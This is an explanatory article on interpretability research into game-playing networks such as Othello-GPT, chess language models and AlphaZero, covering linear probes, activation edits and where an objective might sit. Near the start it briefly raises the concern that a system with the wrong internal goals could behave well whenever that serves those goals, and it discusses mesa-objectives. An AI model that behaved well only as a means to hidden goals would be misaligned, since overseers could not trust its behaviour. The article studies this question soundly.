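# Why finding the board inside a game-playing network does not reveal its objective

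## States, values and objectives, and how researchers look for them in a network

Interpretability is machine-learning research into how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Board games suit it well because their rules are exact and, for any position, a researcher can work out the right answer to a question such as which piece stands where. A game-playing network takes in numbers describing a position, performs arithmetic on them in a stack of layers, and outputs a move or a prediction. Training sets numbers called weights, which then stay the same from game to game. Each new position produces its own activations, which are the intermediate results of the calculation.

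A network's activations can reveal the state of a game. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and every move flips the opposing discs that it encloses. Othello-GPT is a network that receives only the list of moves so far, but a small statistical model called a probe can work out from its activations whether each square is empty, holds a disc of the player to move, or holds one of the opponent's. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) puts the accuracy of such a probe at 99 per cent. Nobody has a comparable probe for the network's objective, which would take the same activations and return "win the game", "hold the corners" or "play any legal move".

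Watching a network's moves doesn't reveal its objective either, because a single good move usually fits several different aims. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the related safety concern that a system with the wrong internal goals could still behave well whenever good behaviour served those goals.

### The terms, on one chess position

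In one chess position, it is White's move. White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on b3, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on c4 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White can take the queen with the b-pawn. White can also play the rook to e8, which is checkmate because Black's own pawns block the king's escape.

The *state* is the set of facts just listed, plus whose turn it is and details such as castling rights. A *concept* is a function that a human defines on the state. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) allows any rule that turns a position into a number. In this position, "Can White capture the queen?" gives 1 for yes, and White's lead in pawns is also 1. Other concepts, such as king safety, depend on somebody's judgement of how much each feature is worth.

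The *policy* is the network's rule for choosing moves, usually a probability for each legal move. In the example position, it might assign 0.7 to taking the queen, 0.2 to the mate and the rest to other moves. The *value estimate* predicts how the game will end, on a scale from −1 (a loss for the side to move) to +1 (a win). Here it should be close to +1. *Reward* is the signal that scores outcomes during training. The example position gets no reward because the game is still going, but White gets +1 once the rook mates on e8. The *training objective* is the quantity that training adjusts the weights to improve, and it can include much besides the reward.

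Under a working definition from 2023, an agent's *internal objective* is the criterion its action-selection mechanism uses to pick actions that lead to its target outcome. In the example, the criterion might be the chance of winning or the amount of material on the board. A network using either criterion might take the queen, because the capture gains material and leaves a position White wins easily. If the network plays the mate instead, the criterion could be winning, winning quickly, or giving check whenever possible.

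Training doesn't settle which objective a network has either. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training, and they lead to different behavior only when the agent meets a blue door.

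A network may also have no internal objective to find. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through options and scores them against an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search; the human who designed it did the optimizing. They call a learned internal objective a mesa-objective and write, "There need not always be a mesa-objective". A chess network might hold thousands of learned responses, such as "rook to the back rank when the king has nowhere to go", with no common objective behind them. The 2023 definition is looser and counts a thermostat's set temperature as an objective, so whether a network has an objective could depend partly on which definition is used.

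### The AlphaZero-style network

Several of the networks that researchers have opened up share a design best known from AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go, which learned from the rules and from games against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the network as

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

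where s is the state, θ stands for the weights, p is the policy and v is the value estimate. A shared body does most of the work. In the version that McGrath and colleagues examined, the body has 20 layers, and each layer produces 16,384 activations, 256 for every square of the board. Two small output parts read the last of those layers. The policy head turns it into p and the value head turns it into v.

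During training the system plays itself, using a tree search (a program outside the network that explores future moves) to choose for both sides. When a game ends, code that knows the rules scores the result as z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. An automatic procedure, gradient descent, then nudges the weights so as to lower

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises bad forecasts. If the value head gives 0.95 in the example position and White goes on to win, the penalty is 0.0025; if White loses, it is about 3.8. In the middle term, π is the distribution over moves produced by the tree search, and the term is smallest when p matches π. The last term keeps the weights from growing large. The formula rewards accurate forecasts and accurate imitation of the search, but no term directly rewards winning. Training favours winning moves through π, because the search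 prefers moves with good expected results.

The search uses both heads. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, written for the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, which builds on the same algorithm, sets out the steps. The program keeps a tree of positions. Starting from the current one, it walks down the tree, and at each step it follows the move with the highest

Q + k · P · √M / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far, and P is the probability that the policy head gave the move. N counts how often the search has followed the move, M counts visits to the position it starts from, and k sets how much the program explores. When the search reaches a new position, the program runs the network on it, stores the policy for later steps, and adds the value estimate to the averages for the moves that led there. If the new position ends the game, the program uses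 the actual result instead of the network's value estimate. After many rounds, it plays the most-visited move.

In the example, suppose the search has visited the starting position 16 times: once to evaluate it, twelve times on the way to the queen capture and three times on the way to the mate. If k is 1 and the capture's average value is 0.95, the capture scores 0.95 + 0.7 × 4/13, or about 1.17. The mate has a much lower policy probability, but its value under the rules is exactly 1, so it scores 1 + 0.2 × 4/4, or 1.20. The next visit therefore goes to the mate. As visits accumulate, the exploration term shrinks and the choice depends increasingly on Q.

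The value head produces a forecast, and a line of ordinary code turns that forecast into a preference by picking the highest score. If that line flipped the sign of Q, the same value head would help a program steer towards losing. An explicit value estimate is therefore weaker evidence about objectives than it first appears.

### Linear probes

A linear probe takes the activations a at some layer and computes a weighted sum:

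ŷ = w · a + b

The vector w has one number for each activation, and b is a constant. For yes/no concepts, the probe also maps the sum into the range from 0 to 1. To train the probe, a researcher labels many positions with the true value y of the concept, then finds the w and b that make the squared errors small. McGrath and colleagues used 100,000 positions for each numerical concept and tested the result on 30,000 others. They also added a penalty that pushes most of the numbers in w to zero, because a probe that is too flexible can learn the concept itself instead of finding it in the network.

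The usual score is

r² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

All of this depends on y varying. If White could capture the queen in every training position, the probe could fit the data perfectly by setting w to zero and b to 1, without using the activations, and the denominator of r² would be zero. McGrath and colleagues balanced their data for yes/no concepts so that half the positions were positive. An objective that stays fixed across all games provides no such variation to learn from. The probe also needs labels, which are easy to supply for "queen on c4" but much harder for an aim that nobody has yet identified.

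A probe's score also means little without a simpler baseline for comparison. One baseline trains the same probe on the raw input, from which White's piece count, for instance, can be computed directly. McGrath and colleagues ran this check and also trained the probe to predict random numbers, to check that it could not fit arbitrary data. Another common baseline trains the probe on a network with random weights. Such a network already represents the position with many more numbers than the input has, which by itself can make a weighted sum more successful. Garg cites earlier work in which random encoders supported high probe accuracy.

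The layers can put information about the position in a form that a simple probe can use, though no layer can hold more of that information than the input did. The comparison with baselines measures how much more usable the layers make it.

Comparing a probe with a simple baseline can overturn a result. Garg built a baseline for Othello-GPT that uses which player placed each disc but ignores flips. It classifies 80 per cent of squares correctly. A linear probe that classifies squares as black, white or empty from the network's activations gets 74 per cent, so its score is not evidence that the network represents anything more than who placed each disc. The probe from the opening example, which labels discs "mine" or "theirs", gets 99 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the matching baseline, so the baseline does not explain that result.

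Even a probe score far above every baseline does not show that the network uses what the probe found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives two reasons. The probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the property, as word frequency is correlated with part of speech. Or the network may represent the property, but its later layers never use it.

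### Interventions

To test whether a network uses information in its activations, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a network that counts objects in images, using a method called activation patching. They ran the network on a picture with two objects and on a copy with one object removed. Then they ran the one-object picture again, but at a chosen layer they replaced the activations for one patch of the image with those from the two-object run before letting the network finish. If the answer changes from 1 to 2, the substituted activations influence the count.

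How accurately a probe could decode the total count from a layer did not show whether the network used that information there. In the last layers, a probe could read the count with over 90 per cent accuracy from the patches containing objects, but transplanting those patches had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, yet a transplant could change the answer.

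A finer version swaps only the component of the activations along one direction v, such as the direction a probe has found:

a_new = a_base + (v · a_source − v · a_base) v

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) applied this swap to the language model Llama-2-7B and people's birth years. The base might be someone born in the 1920s and the source someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses v for birth year, the swap should shift the decade it predicts towards the 1980s. Swapping along the direction of the probe that best fit the data left an error of 13.7, the same as not intervening. A probe with a penalty on large weights decoded the year less accurately, but swapping along its direction cut the error to 7.1.

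The reason lies in the arithmetic of fitting. Along each independent direction of variation in the activations, the probe's weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov measures how the activations along that direction vary with the target, σ² is how much they vary at all, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ at zero, a direction along which the activations barely move can get an enormous weight from a sliver of accidental correlation. Their decoding scores for Llama come from the same prompts they fitted the probes on, which flatters the unpenalised probe. The failed intervention doesn't depend on that.

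Researchers can also remove the information a probe has found and test whether the network's performance drops, a method called *amnesic probing*. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports earlier work showing that a property's probe score does not necessarily reflect its importance to the task.

On the chess position, a researcher might find the direction for "White can capture the queen", set it to the value it takes when the queen is safe, and check whether the 0.7 on the capture falls. McGrath and colleagues did not run interventions of this kind, but they point to the difficulties. Chess concepts depend on one another. If the queen is pinned to the king, for example, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check. An edit may also produce activations that no real position would, and the later layers may then compute nonsense.

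Even if the edit lowers the probability of the capture, this only shows that the network uses the fact about the queen. It doesn't reveal the network's objective, because almost any sensible criterion for choosing chess moves would take a hanging queen into account.

### Three places an objective could sit

The objective might be represented in the network's activations. For each position, the network might compute something that ranks the available moves, or some representation of the outcome it is steering towards. This seems to happen in a language model studied by Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026). In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, they gave the model coding jobs made of several sub-tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. They could read the next sub-task from the outputs of 122 of the model's attention heads (the components that move information between words) before the model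 began writing it. When they transplanted that signal into a program in another language, the model carried out the transplanted sub-task there, with an average success rate of about 87 per cent. But unlike a chess network, the model was given written instructions. The sub-task varied from prompt to prompt and was written in the prompt, and the researchers argue that the model keeps re-reading it.

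An objective could also be encoded in the weights, as a fixed tendency that shapes every calculation. A network might favour mating moves because of how its last layers combine their inputs, with no activation standing for "mate is good". In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained probes to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded, since many different settings of the weights can implement the same goal. That seems too strong. Running the networks on a few test inputs would presumably have distinguished the two groups, so the weights did determine the task, in a form that those probes couldn't read.

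The last possible location is code outside the network. AlphaZero's search program contains the rules of chess, recognises checkmate, scores it at +1 and favours moves with high average scores. Someone looking for where the preference for winning enters AlphaZero's choice of move could point to that code without examining the network. A preference can also be in more than one of these places. Training makes the policy head imitate the search, so a preference that began in the code may also end up in the weights.

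For any network, one has to ask what researchers have decoded from its activations and whether the network uses that information to choose moves. If some criterion ranks the moves, one also has to ask whether that criterion is in the activations, the weights or the surrounding program.

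## Othello-GPT and chess language models: a readable board in networks trained to predict moves

Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves, yet a probe can read the board from the network with 99 per cent accuracy. Turning that list into a position takes work because discs change colour during play. A player must place each new disc so that one or more opposing discs lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs. Every enclosed disc then flips to the player's colour. The game ends when neither side can move, and the player with more discs wins.

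Othello starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on d5 and e4. Suppose Black opens on d3. The white disc on d4 is then between two black discs, so it flips to black. White replies on c3, which encloses d4 along the diagonal that ends at e5, and the disc flips back to white. Black then plays c4, which encloses d4 between c4 and e4, flipping it to black again. The disc on d4 has changed colour three times, but d4 doesn't appear in the move list "d3, c3, c4". Black's move to c4 was legal only because White had just flipped d4. Anything that predicts legal moves reliably has to keep track of flips like these, or find a shortcut that gives the same answers.

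Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, introduced Othello-GPT to see what a network would learn from move lists alone. It is a GPT, the type of network behind chatbots, with eight layers and 512 activations per move at each layer. Its vocabulary has 60 items, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

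Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues also trained a network on data that excluded every game beginning with one particular move, which removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. On games it could not have seen, only 0.02 per cent of its predictions were illegal.

### How the board turned out to be linear

Li and colleagues then trained probes to label every square black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, only modestly better than the roughly 27 per cent on a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe, itself a small two-layer network, got 1.7 per cent wrong on the trained network and about 26 per cent wrong on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

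A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that earlier linear probes had done poorly because of their labels. They trained linear probes on the same network to label each disc "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours". The best of these reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, while linear probes that used black and white as the labels never exceeded 75 per cent.

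A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour, +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m · t

If the activations represent m (whether a disc belongs to the player to move) along some direction, that direction matches the disc's colour on Black's turns and has the opposite sign on White's. The colour is therefore the product of m and t (whose turn it is). No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, so over a whole game a linear black/white probe gets almost no information about colour from m. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which is probably how the original probe succeeded.

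Labelling discs as mine or yours also suits the task, because the test for a legal move is then the same for both players. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads take information only from the current player's earlier moves, and others only from the opponent's. After the first layer's attention heads have run, a probe can already tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy. Later layers also hold a linear record of which discs the latest move flipped.

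### Editing one square

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited the board inside the network. After d3 and c3, for example, Black has four legal moves: b3, c4, e6 and f5. If the disc on d4 were black instead of white, c4 would enclose nothing and become illegal, while b2 and f6 would become legal. The aim is to make the network predict moves as if d4 were black while giving it the same list of moves as input.

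The network first processes the two moves as far as its fifth layer. At that point the probe, applied to the activations x for the latest move, labels d4 white. The researchers calculate how the probe's error L, measured against the edited board, would respond to a small change in each activation. They then shift the activations in the direction that reduces the error:

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

Here α is the step size. Once the probe labels d4 black, the next layer tends to undo the edit, because it also uses the activations for earlier moves, which still fit the original board. So the researchers repeat the edit after each remaining layer before the network outputs its move probabilities.

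For scoring, a move counts as predicted if its probability exceeds 1/(2N), where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. In the example, N is 5 and the threshold is 0.1. An edit with no effect would leave a probability of about 0.25 on each of the original four moves, which makes three errors because c4 is still predicted and b2 and f6 are missing. Over 1,000 test cases, the average was 2.23 errors without the edit and 0.22 with the edit. On a second set of 1,000 cases, in which the edited board could not arise in any legal game, the average fell from 1.76 to 0.18. Edits based on the linear black/white probes did worse than no edit.

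With the new labels the procedure became much simpler. Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated adjustments with one addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

where p is the linear probe's direction for, say, "d4 is mine". On their test, this cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the more elaborate method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors.

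Othello-GPT doesn't always need the full board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues found, more and more often, that the correct set of legal moves appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the game goes on, fewer squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, which suggests the network uses both the board and some shortcut.

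### What the later tests left standing

In the re-test of October 2026, Garg built in stages a baseline that ignores flips, to show how much each kind of information about the moves helps predict the board. Guessing the most common label gets 46 per cent of squares right. A model given only the square and the move number gets 62 per cent, and details of the last few moves raise this to 66. Adding who placed each disc, and how long ago, brings it to the complete baseline's 80 per cent. A linear model reaches 76 per cent from the same information, slightly more than the linear black/white probe gets from the network's activations.

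Garg then measured how much of the remaining gap each probe closes:

U = (probe accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The top of the scale is exactly 1 because the moves fully determine the board. The linear mine/theirs probe closes 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and 1. A nonlinear black/white probe has an accuracy of 0.89 and closes only 45 per cent. Both figures are probably too low, because Garg's probes had less training data than the original ones. The baseline could also rise if it included a rough guess at the flips, but no plausible baseline of that kind would reach 99 per cent. The test supports the 2023 version of the claim better than the 2022 version.

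*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports board layouts in seven language models trained on Othello moves, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5.

### The objective of a move predictor

Training adjusted Othello-GPT's weights to lower −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the next move in the game. Because the games consist of random legal moves, the network does best in a position with four legal moves by giving each a probability of about 0.25. The formula doesn't take into account who won the game or how good the move was. Nothing in this training pushes the network towards winning, so finding an accurate representation of the board inside it is not evidence that it aims to win.

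Legality is a better candidate for Othello-GPT's internal objective. The training objective alone doesn't establish this, since the network might follow some other criterion that agrees with legality on the training games. Researchers partly tested this by editing the network's internal board into positions that no legal sequence of moves can reach. Its predictions still followed the rules on those boards, with few errors.

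Li and colleagues also used their edits to map what a prediction depends on. They changed one square at a time in the network's internal board and recorded how far the probability of a given move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced Othello player might guess the network's goal from these maps without knowing how it was trained.

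People can guess that Othello-GPT's rule is to play a legal move because legality depends on a few discs in a line and any Othello player already has the concept. The guess comes from looking at many edits and their effects, though, and the maps don't identify an activation that represents "play a legal move". The rule seems to lie in the weights of the later layers, which turn boards into move probabilities the same way every time. Nobody has shown that those layers search through options, so there is no evidence that Othello-GPT is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Legality could still count as its objective under the looser definition that covers thermostats.

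The rule does appear in the activations when it varies from game to game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) invented variants of Othello. In one, only the two outermost enclosed discs flip. In another, enclosed discs disappear, and a player may move next to any disc of their own colour. They trained each network on 40 million games, half from each of two rule sets, without labelling the games by rule set.

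Some move lists are legal under both rule sets but lead to different boards. The best prediction then mixes the two:

P(x | s) = Σ P(g | s) · 1[x is legal in g] / (number of legal moves in g)

where s is the move list, x is a possible next move, and the sum runs over the two games g. If both games are equally likely and a move is one of four legal moves in the first but illegal in the second, it should get 0.5 × 1/4, or 0.125. The networks came close to this ideal, scoring at least 0.98 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is random guessing.

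These networks don't keep a separate board for each rule set. A probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other nearly as well as that game's own probe. In a further test, Chawla and colleagues kept the rules the same and scrambled the vocabulary of one game, so that each item stood for a different square. The two sets of probe directions then looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03 where 1 means identical. After a rotation, the similarity was 0.98. (Rotating random directions to fit gets 0.68.)

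The middle layers also carry a signal for which game is in progress. When Chawla and colleagues pushed this signal one way or the other on an ambiguous move list, the network switched the rules it applied, and a matched control edit had no such effect. This is probably the closest that work on Othello networks has come to locating a criterion for choosing moves. The researchers could find the signal because the rules changed between games and they could label every game with its rules. But the signal still only describes the game in progress. There is no known signal for the network's constant tendency to predict moves that fit whatever rules apply.

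### Does training to win discard the board?

A network trained to predict random moves is unlikely to have learned to aim at winning, but Li and colleagues also trained a second network on championship games between human players. The board is harder to read from this second network. Their best nonlinear probe mislabels 9.4 per cent of its squares, against 1.7 per cent for the network trained on random games.

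In an online discussion of the Othello results, one commenter took this gap as an example of how reward affects a network. The commenter argued that a network trained to maximise reward needs only the facts about the position that bear on the best move, and that training will remove the rest. If Othello had a button that won the game on the first move, for example, an optimal player would learn to press it and learn nothing about the discs.

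The championship network can't support this argument because Li and colleagues didn't train it with reward. Like the other network, it learned to predict the next move in game records. There is also little sign that it was the superior player the commenter took it for, since 5.17 per cent of its top predictions were illegal. The other network also had roughly 178 times as many training games. Li and colleagues collected 140,526 championship games and set a fifth aside for validation, which left about 112,000 for training.

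Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the small dataset was to blame and tested the idea in chess, where human games are plentiful. Karvonen trained two networks on 16 million games from the website Lichess to predict the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. Linear probes on the larger network, which has 16 layers, identified the contents of a square (empty, or one of twelve kinds of piece) with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 per cent on a network with random weights.

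| Network | Training games | Illegal predictions | Squares mislabelled by the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random moves (Li and colleagues) | 20 million | 0.01% | 1.7% (nonlinear) |
| Othello, championship games (Li and colleagues) | about 112,000 | 5.17% | 9.4% (nonlinear) |
| Chess, human games (Karvonen) | 16 million | 0.2% | 0.4% (linear) |

The chess network uses its board too. Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, and checked whether the network's next moves were legal on a board without the piece. Only 41 per cent were legal without the edit, mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece. The edit raised the share to 92 per cent.

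A network trained on purposeful human games can represent the board accurately. The championship data may still have hurt the Othello network for some reason besides their quantity. The board is easier to track in chess than in Othello because a chess move changes only a few squares. The cleanest comparison would be an Othello network trained on 112,000 random games, but neither Li and colleagues nor Karvonen report one. The maps of which squares matter also count against the commenter's reading, because in the championship network a predicted move depended on many squares besides the ones that made it legal. Predicting good moves seems to have made more of the board relevant, although the maps are less reliable for this network because the probes read its board less accurately.

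The argument is still partly right. Training on reward does not encourage a network to keep facts that never affect the best move, just as training on legal moves does not encourage it to keep facts that never affect legality. How much this matters depends on the game. In Othello, the player with more discs at the end wins, so a strong player may need to know the colour of discs that no longer affect which moves are legal.

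The commenter also pointed to chess endgame databases, which play perfectly and contain no human concepts of chess. These databases show that perfect play doesn't require concepts such as king safety, but they still need the board state, because they look up each answer by the complete position.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner replied that the claim about optimal players was strong and asked for a result showing that such networks actually reach optimal play. In practice, developers stop training well before then. Turner added that even a single optimal policy can come from many different settings of the weights, some of which use a model of the board while others use rules of thumb. On this view, researchers should study which of these solutions training tends to find from a given starting point. Turner also objected to saying that a trained agent "only wants to maximize reward", arguing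 that this confuses the learning process with the network it produces.

The commenter partly agreed, and expected large pretrained models to keep much of their knowledge of the world even after training on reward. The remaining disagreement was about simple games like Othello, where the only evidence offered was the championship network. Testing the claim would require training two otherwise similar networks on the same number of games, one to predict moves and one to win, and probing both.

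### Player skill in a chess network

Human games, unlike random ones, have players of different strengths. A strong player and a beginner will often choose different moves in the same position, so a network can predict moves better if it estimates the player's strength. Karvonen tested for this by training a linear probe to classify players from the network's activations as rated below 1550 or above 2050 in Elo, the standard measure of chess strength. The probe was right 90.5 per cent of the time on the 16-layer network and 69.3 per cent of the time on a network with random weights.

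Karvonen then changed the network's estimate of player skill. Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. The result is a direction for skill, which one can add to the network's activations or subtract from them as it plays. In the test, the network played Stockfish, a strong open-source chess engine, at its lowest setting, rated about 1300. Each figure in the table is the network's score over 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

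| 16-layer network | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal starting position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

In the second row, the network plays far worse than usual after 20 random moves, and adding skill raises its score by a factor of 2.6. Karvonen argues that random moves resemble weak play, so the network predicts the moves weak players would make next. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of such games as low-skill.

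If the network chose its moves by their chance of winning, a bad opening would not lead it to keep playing badly. Unfamiliar positions probably explain part of the drop, because the edit that adds skill doesn't bring the score back to 69.6 per cent. But that edit made the network win far more often without giving it any new information about the position. The network could already find better moves and wasn't making full use of that ability, as one would expect if it chooses moves by how likely they are to come next.

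The skill direction represents how well somebody plays, not their goal, since a beginner is trying to win just as much as a grandmaster is. Adding the direction makes the network win more. Subtracting it makes the network lose because it then imitates weak players who are trying to win, not players who are trying to lose.

Skill was also easy to find for the same reason as the rule sets in MetaOthello. It differs from game to game, it affects which moves come next, and Lichess supplies a rating for every player. The players' aim meets none of these conditions, because nearly everybody in the data is trying to win. If half the games came from people trying to lose, representing that difference would help the network predict moves, and a researcher could train a probe to detect it. Even then, the probe would detect the network's representation of the players' aim, while the network itself would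 still be predicting text.

### A language model rewarded for good moves

The Othello and chess networks discussed so far all learned by prediction. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, studied small language models trained with reward to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The prompt describes the board in words, and the model writes out some reasoning followed by a move. The reward gives equal weight to a legal move, the right format and a correct answer. In the best-move task, an answer is correct if a complete search of the game rates the move as best. Such a search is easy because the game has only 5,478 reachable positions.

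The best trained model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, found a best move in 77 per cent of the positions held back from training. Untrained models forced to use the same answer template did so in at most 8 per cent.

Nagar and Tan probed the activations at the end of the prompt, before and after this training. They report AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random position with the label higher than a random position without it. A perfect probe gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

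| Label | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stage of the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Legality of the board | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Strategic situation | 0.686 | 0.684 |

"Legality" means something different here than it did in Othello. The probe separates boards that can arise in a real game from boards that can't, and counting the pieces partly does this too. The trained model didn't act on this difference and produced ordinary moves on impossible boards.

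These results are some evidence on whether training on reward removes a model's representation of the game state. After that training, whose turn it was and the stage of the game could still be decoded perfectly, although the turn accounted for less of the main variation in the middle layers' activations. The evidence is weak for Othello, because the prompt describes the whole board, so the model never had to compute it from a list of moves, and because the training started from a model that could already read the description.

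The strategic label is the closest to an evaluation. Nagar and Tan's procedure first sets aside finished games. It then labels a position a "guaranteed win" if the player to move can force a win, and a "must block" if there is no forced win and the opponent threatens to complete a line. The remaining positions are either draws with best play or losses with no immediate threat. The categories therefore mix the expected result with the tactics of the next move. "Must block" includes both positions that a block saves and positions that are lost anyway, and "draw" includes games that are already over. A probe for the expected result alone might have scored differently.

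The score of 0.69 is well above chance, as the best result from shuffled labels, using a slightly different probe, was 0.56. A nonlinear probe scored only 0.75 before training and 0.73 after. So the model became much better at choosing moves with no measurable change in how well a probe could read the strategic situation. Nagar and Tan conclude that training made the model rely more on cues in the prompt and did not give it new strategic concepts.

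That conclusion may go beyond what was measured. The probes read the middle of the network at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The model could work out the strategic situation later, as it writes. Nagar and Tan's own intervention suggests probing at that later stage. They took pairs of boards that differ in the position of one piece and have different best moves. When they copied the activations at the answer position from one board's run into the other's, at layer 25 of 28, the model switched to the first board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs. Activations from an unrelated board transferred that board's move in only 12. The same swap at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing. The information that determines the move is present late in the network and late in the text, but the published strategic scores were measured earlier in both.

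Even a perfect score on the strategic label would not have revealed the model's objective. "Guaranteed win" is a fact about the position, and that fact would be just as useful to a model trained to lose on purpose.

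## AlphaZero: human chess concepts and the value estimate

AlphaZero's network receives the board as a stack of 8×8 grids of numbers, so it doesn't have to work out where the pieces are. For the current position, twelve grids mark the pieces, one for each kind of piece on each side, so a knight on f3 puts a 1 on the f3 square of one grid. Other grids record castling rights, repetitions and move counts, and the stack also covers the previous seven positions. When Black is to move, the program turns the board round, so the same grids always show the pieces of the player to move. AlphaZero's input therefore already includes the "mine or theirs" labelling that Othello-GPT had to learn.

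Finding a rook on e1 in AlphaZero's activations would therefore show very little. McGrath and colleagues instead asked whether its layers contain the concepts that human players use to judge a position, such as king safety. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so any human concepts in its layers can't have come from human games.

AlphaZero also has an explicit evaluation, unlike Othello-GPT and the chess language models. Its value head outputs one for every position, so researchers don't have to search the activations for it. It remains unclear what goes into that number and whether we can learn anything about an objective from it.

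### Probing 20 layers over a million training steps

Most of the evaluative concepts came from Stockfish 8, a version of the chess engine that predates its use of a neural network. Its programmers wrote the evaluation by hand as a sum of terms such as material, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The code for each term can label any number of positions automatically. McGrath and colleagues added 116 concepts of their own, mostly specific features such as pins, forks and pawn structure.

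The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games. For each concept, they trained a separate probe on every layer of the network, at many points during a training run of a million steps. This produced a grid of scores for each concept, arranged by layer and training step. The grid includes the two usual baselines, the raw input (layer zero) and a network with random weights (step zero). Probes for random labels scored zero everywhere.

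In networks with at least 64,000 steps of training, a linear probe can predict Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75 after 10 layers. The r² is very low early in training, starts to climb after about 16,000 steps and levels off at 128,000. Many other concepts become much easier to decode at around 32,000 steps. From then on, their scores typically rise over the first ten layers and stay level in later layers. AlphaZero's opening moves also change abruptly in this period. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that the bishop pair shows up most clearly very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

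Part of the rise with depth comes from how the network moves information across the board. Each layer combines a square's activations only with those of nearby squares, so information about a bishop on a1 takes several layers to reach h8. A probe for whether the queen can be captured can therefore detect a threat from a neighbouring piece at an earlier layer than one from across the board.

The deeper the layer, the easier it is to decode whether the opponent threatens mate in one move. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead. Researchers have since tested this possibility more directly in Leela Chess Zero.

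For Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance terms, the scores peak in an early layer and then fall. The imbalance term gives a bonus for certain combinations of pieces, and the material term depends on where the pieces stand as well as on the piece count. When McGrath and colleagues probed for a plain difference in piece counts, the scores rose with depth. So the later layers seem to hold a measure of who has more material, but not Stockfish's version of it.

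The falls could mean that the network uses the information and then discards it, or that it keeps the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. The probes can't distinguish these possibilities.

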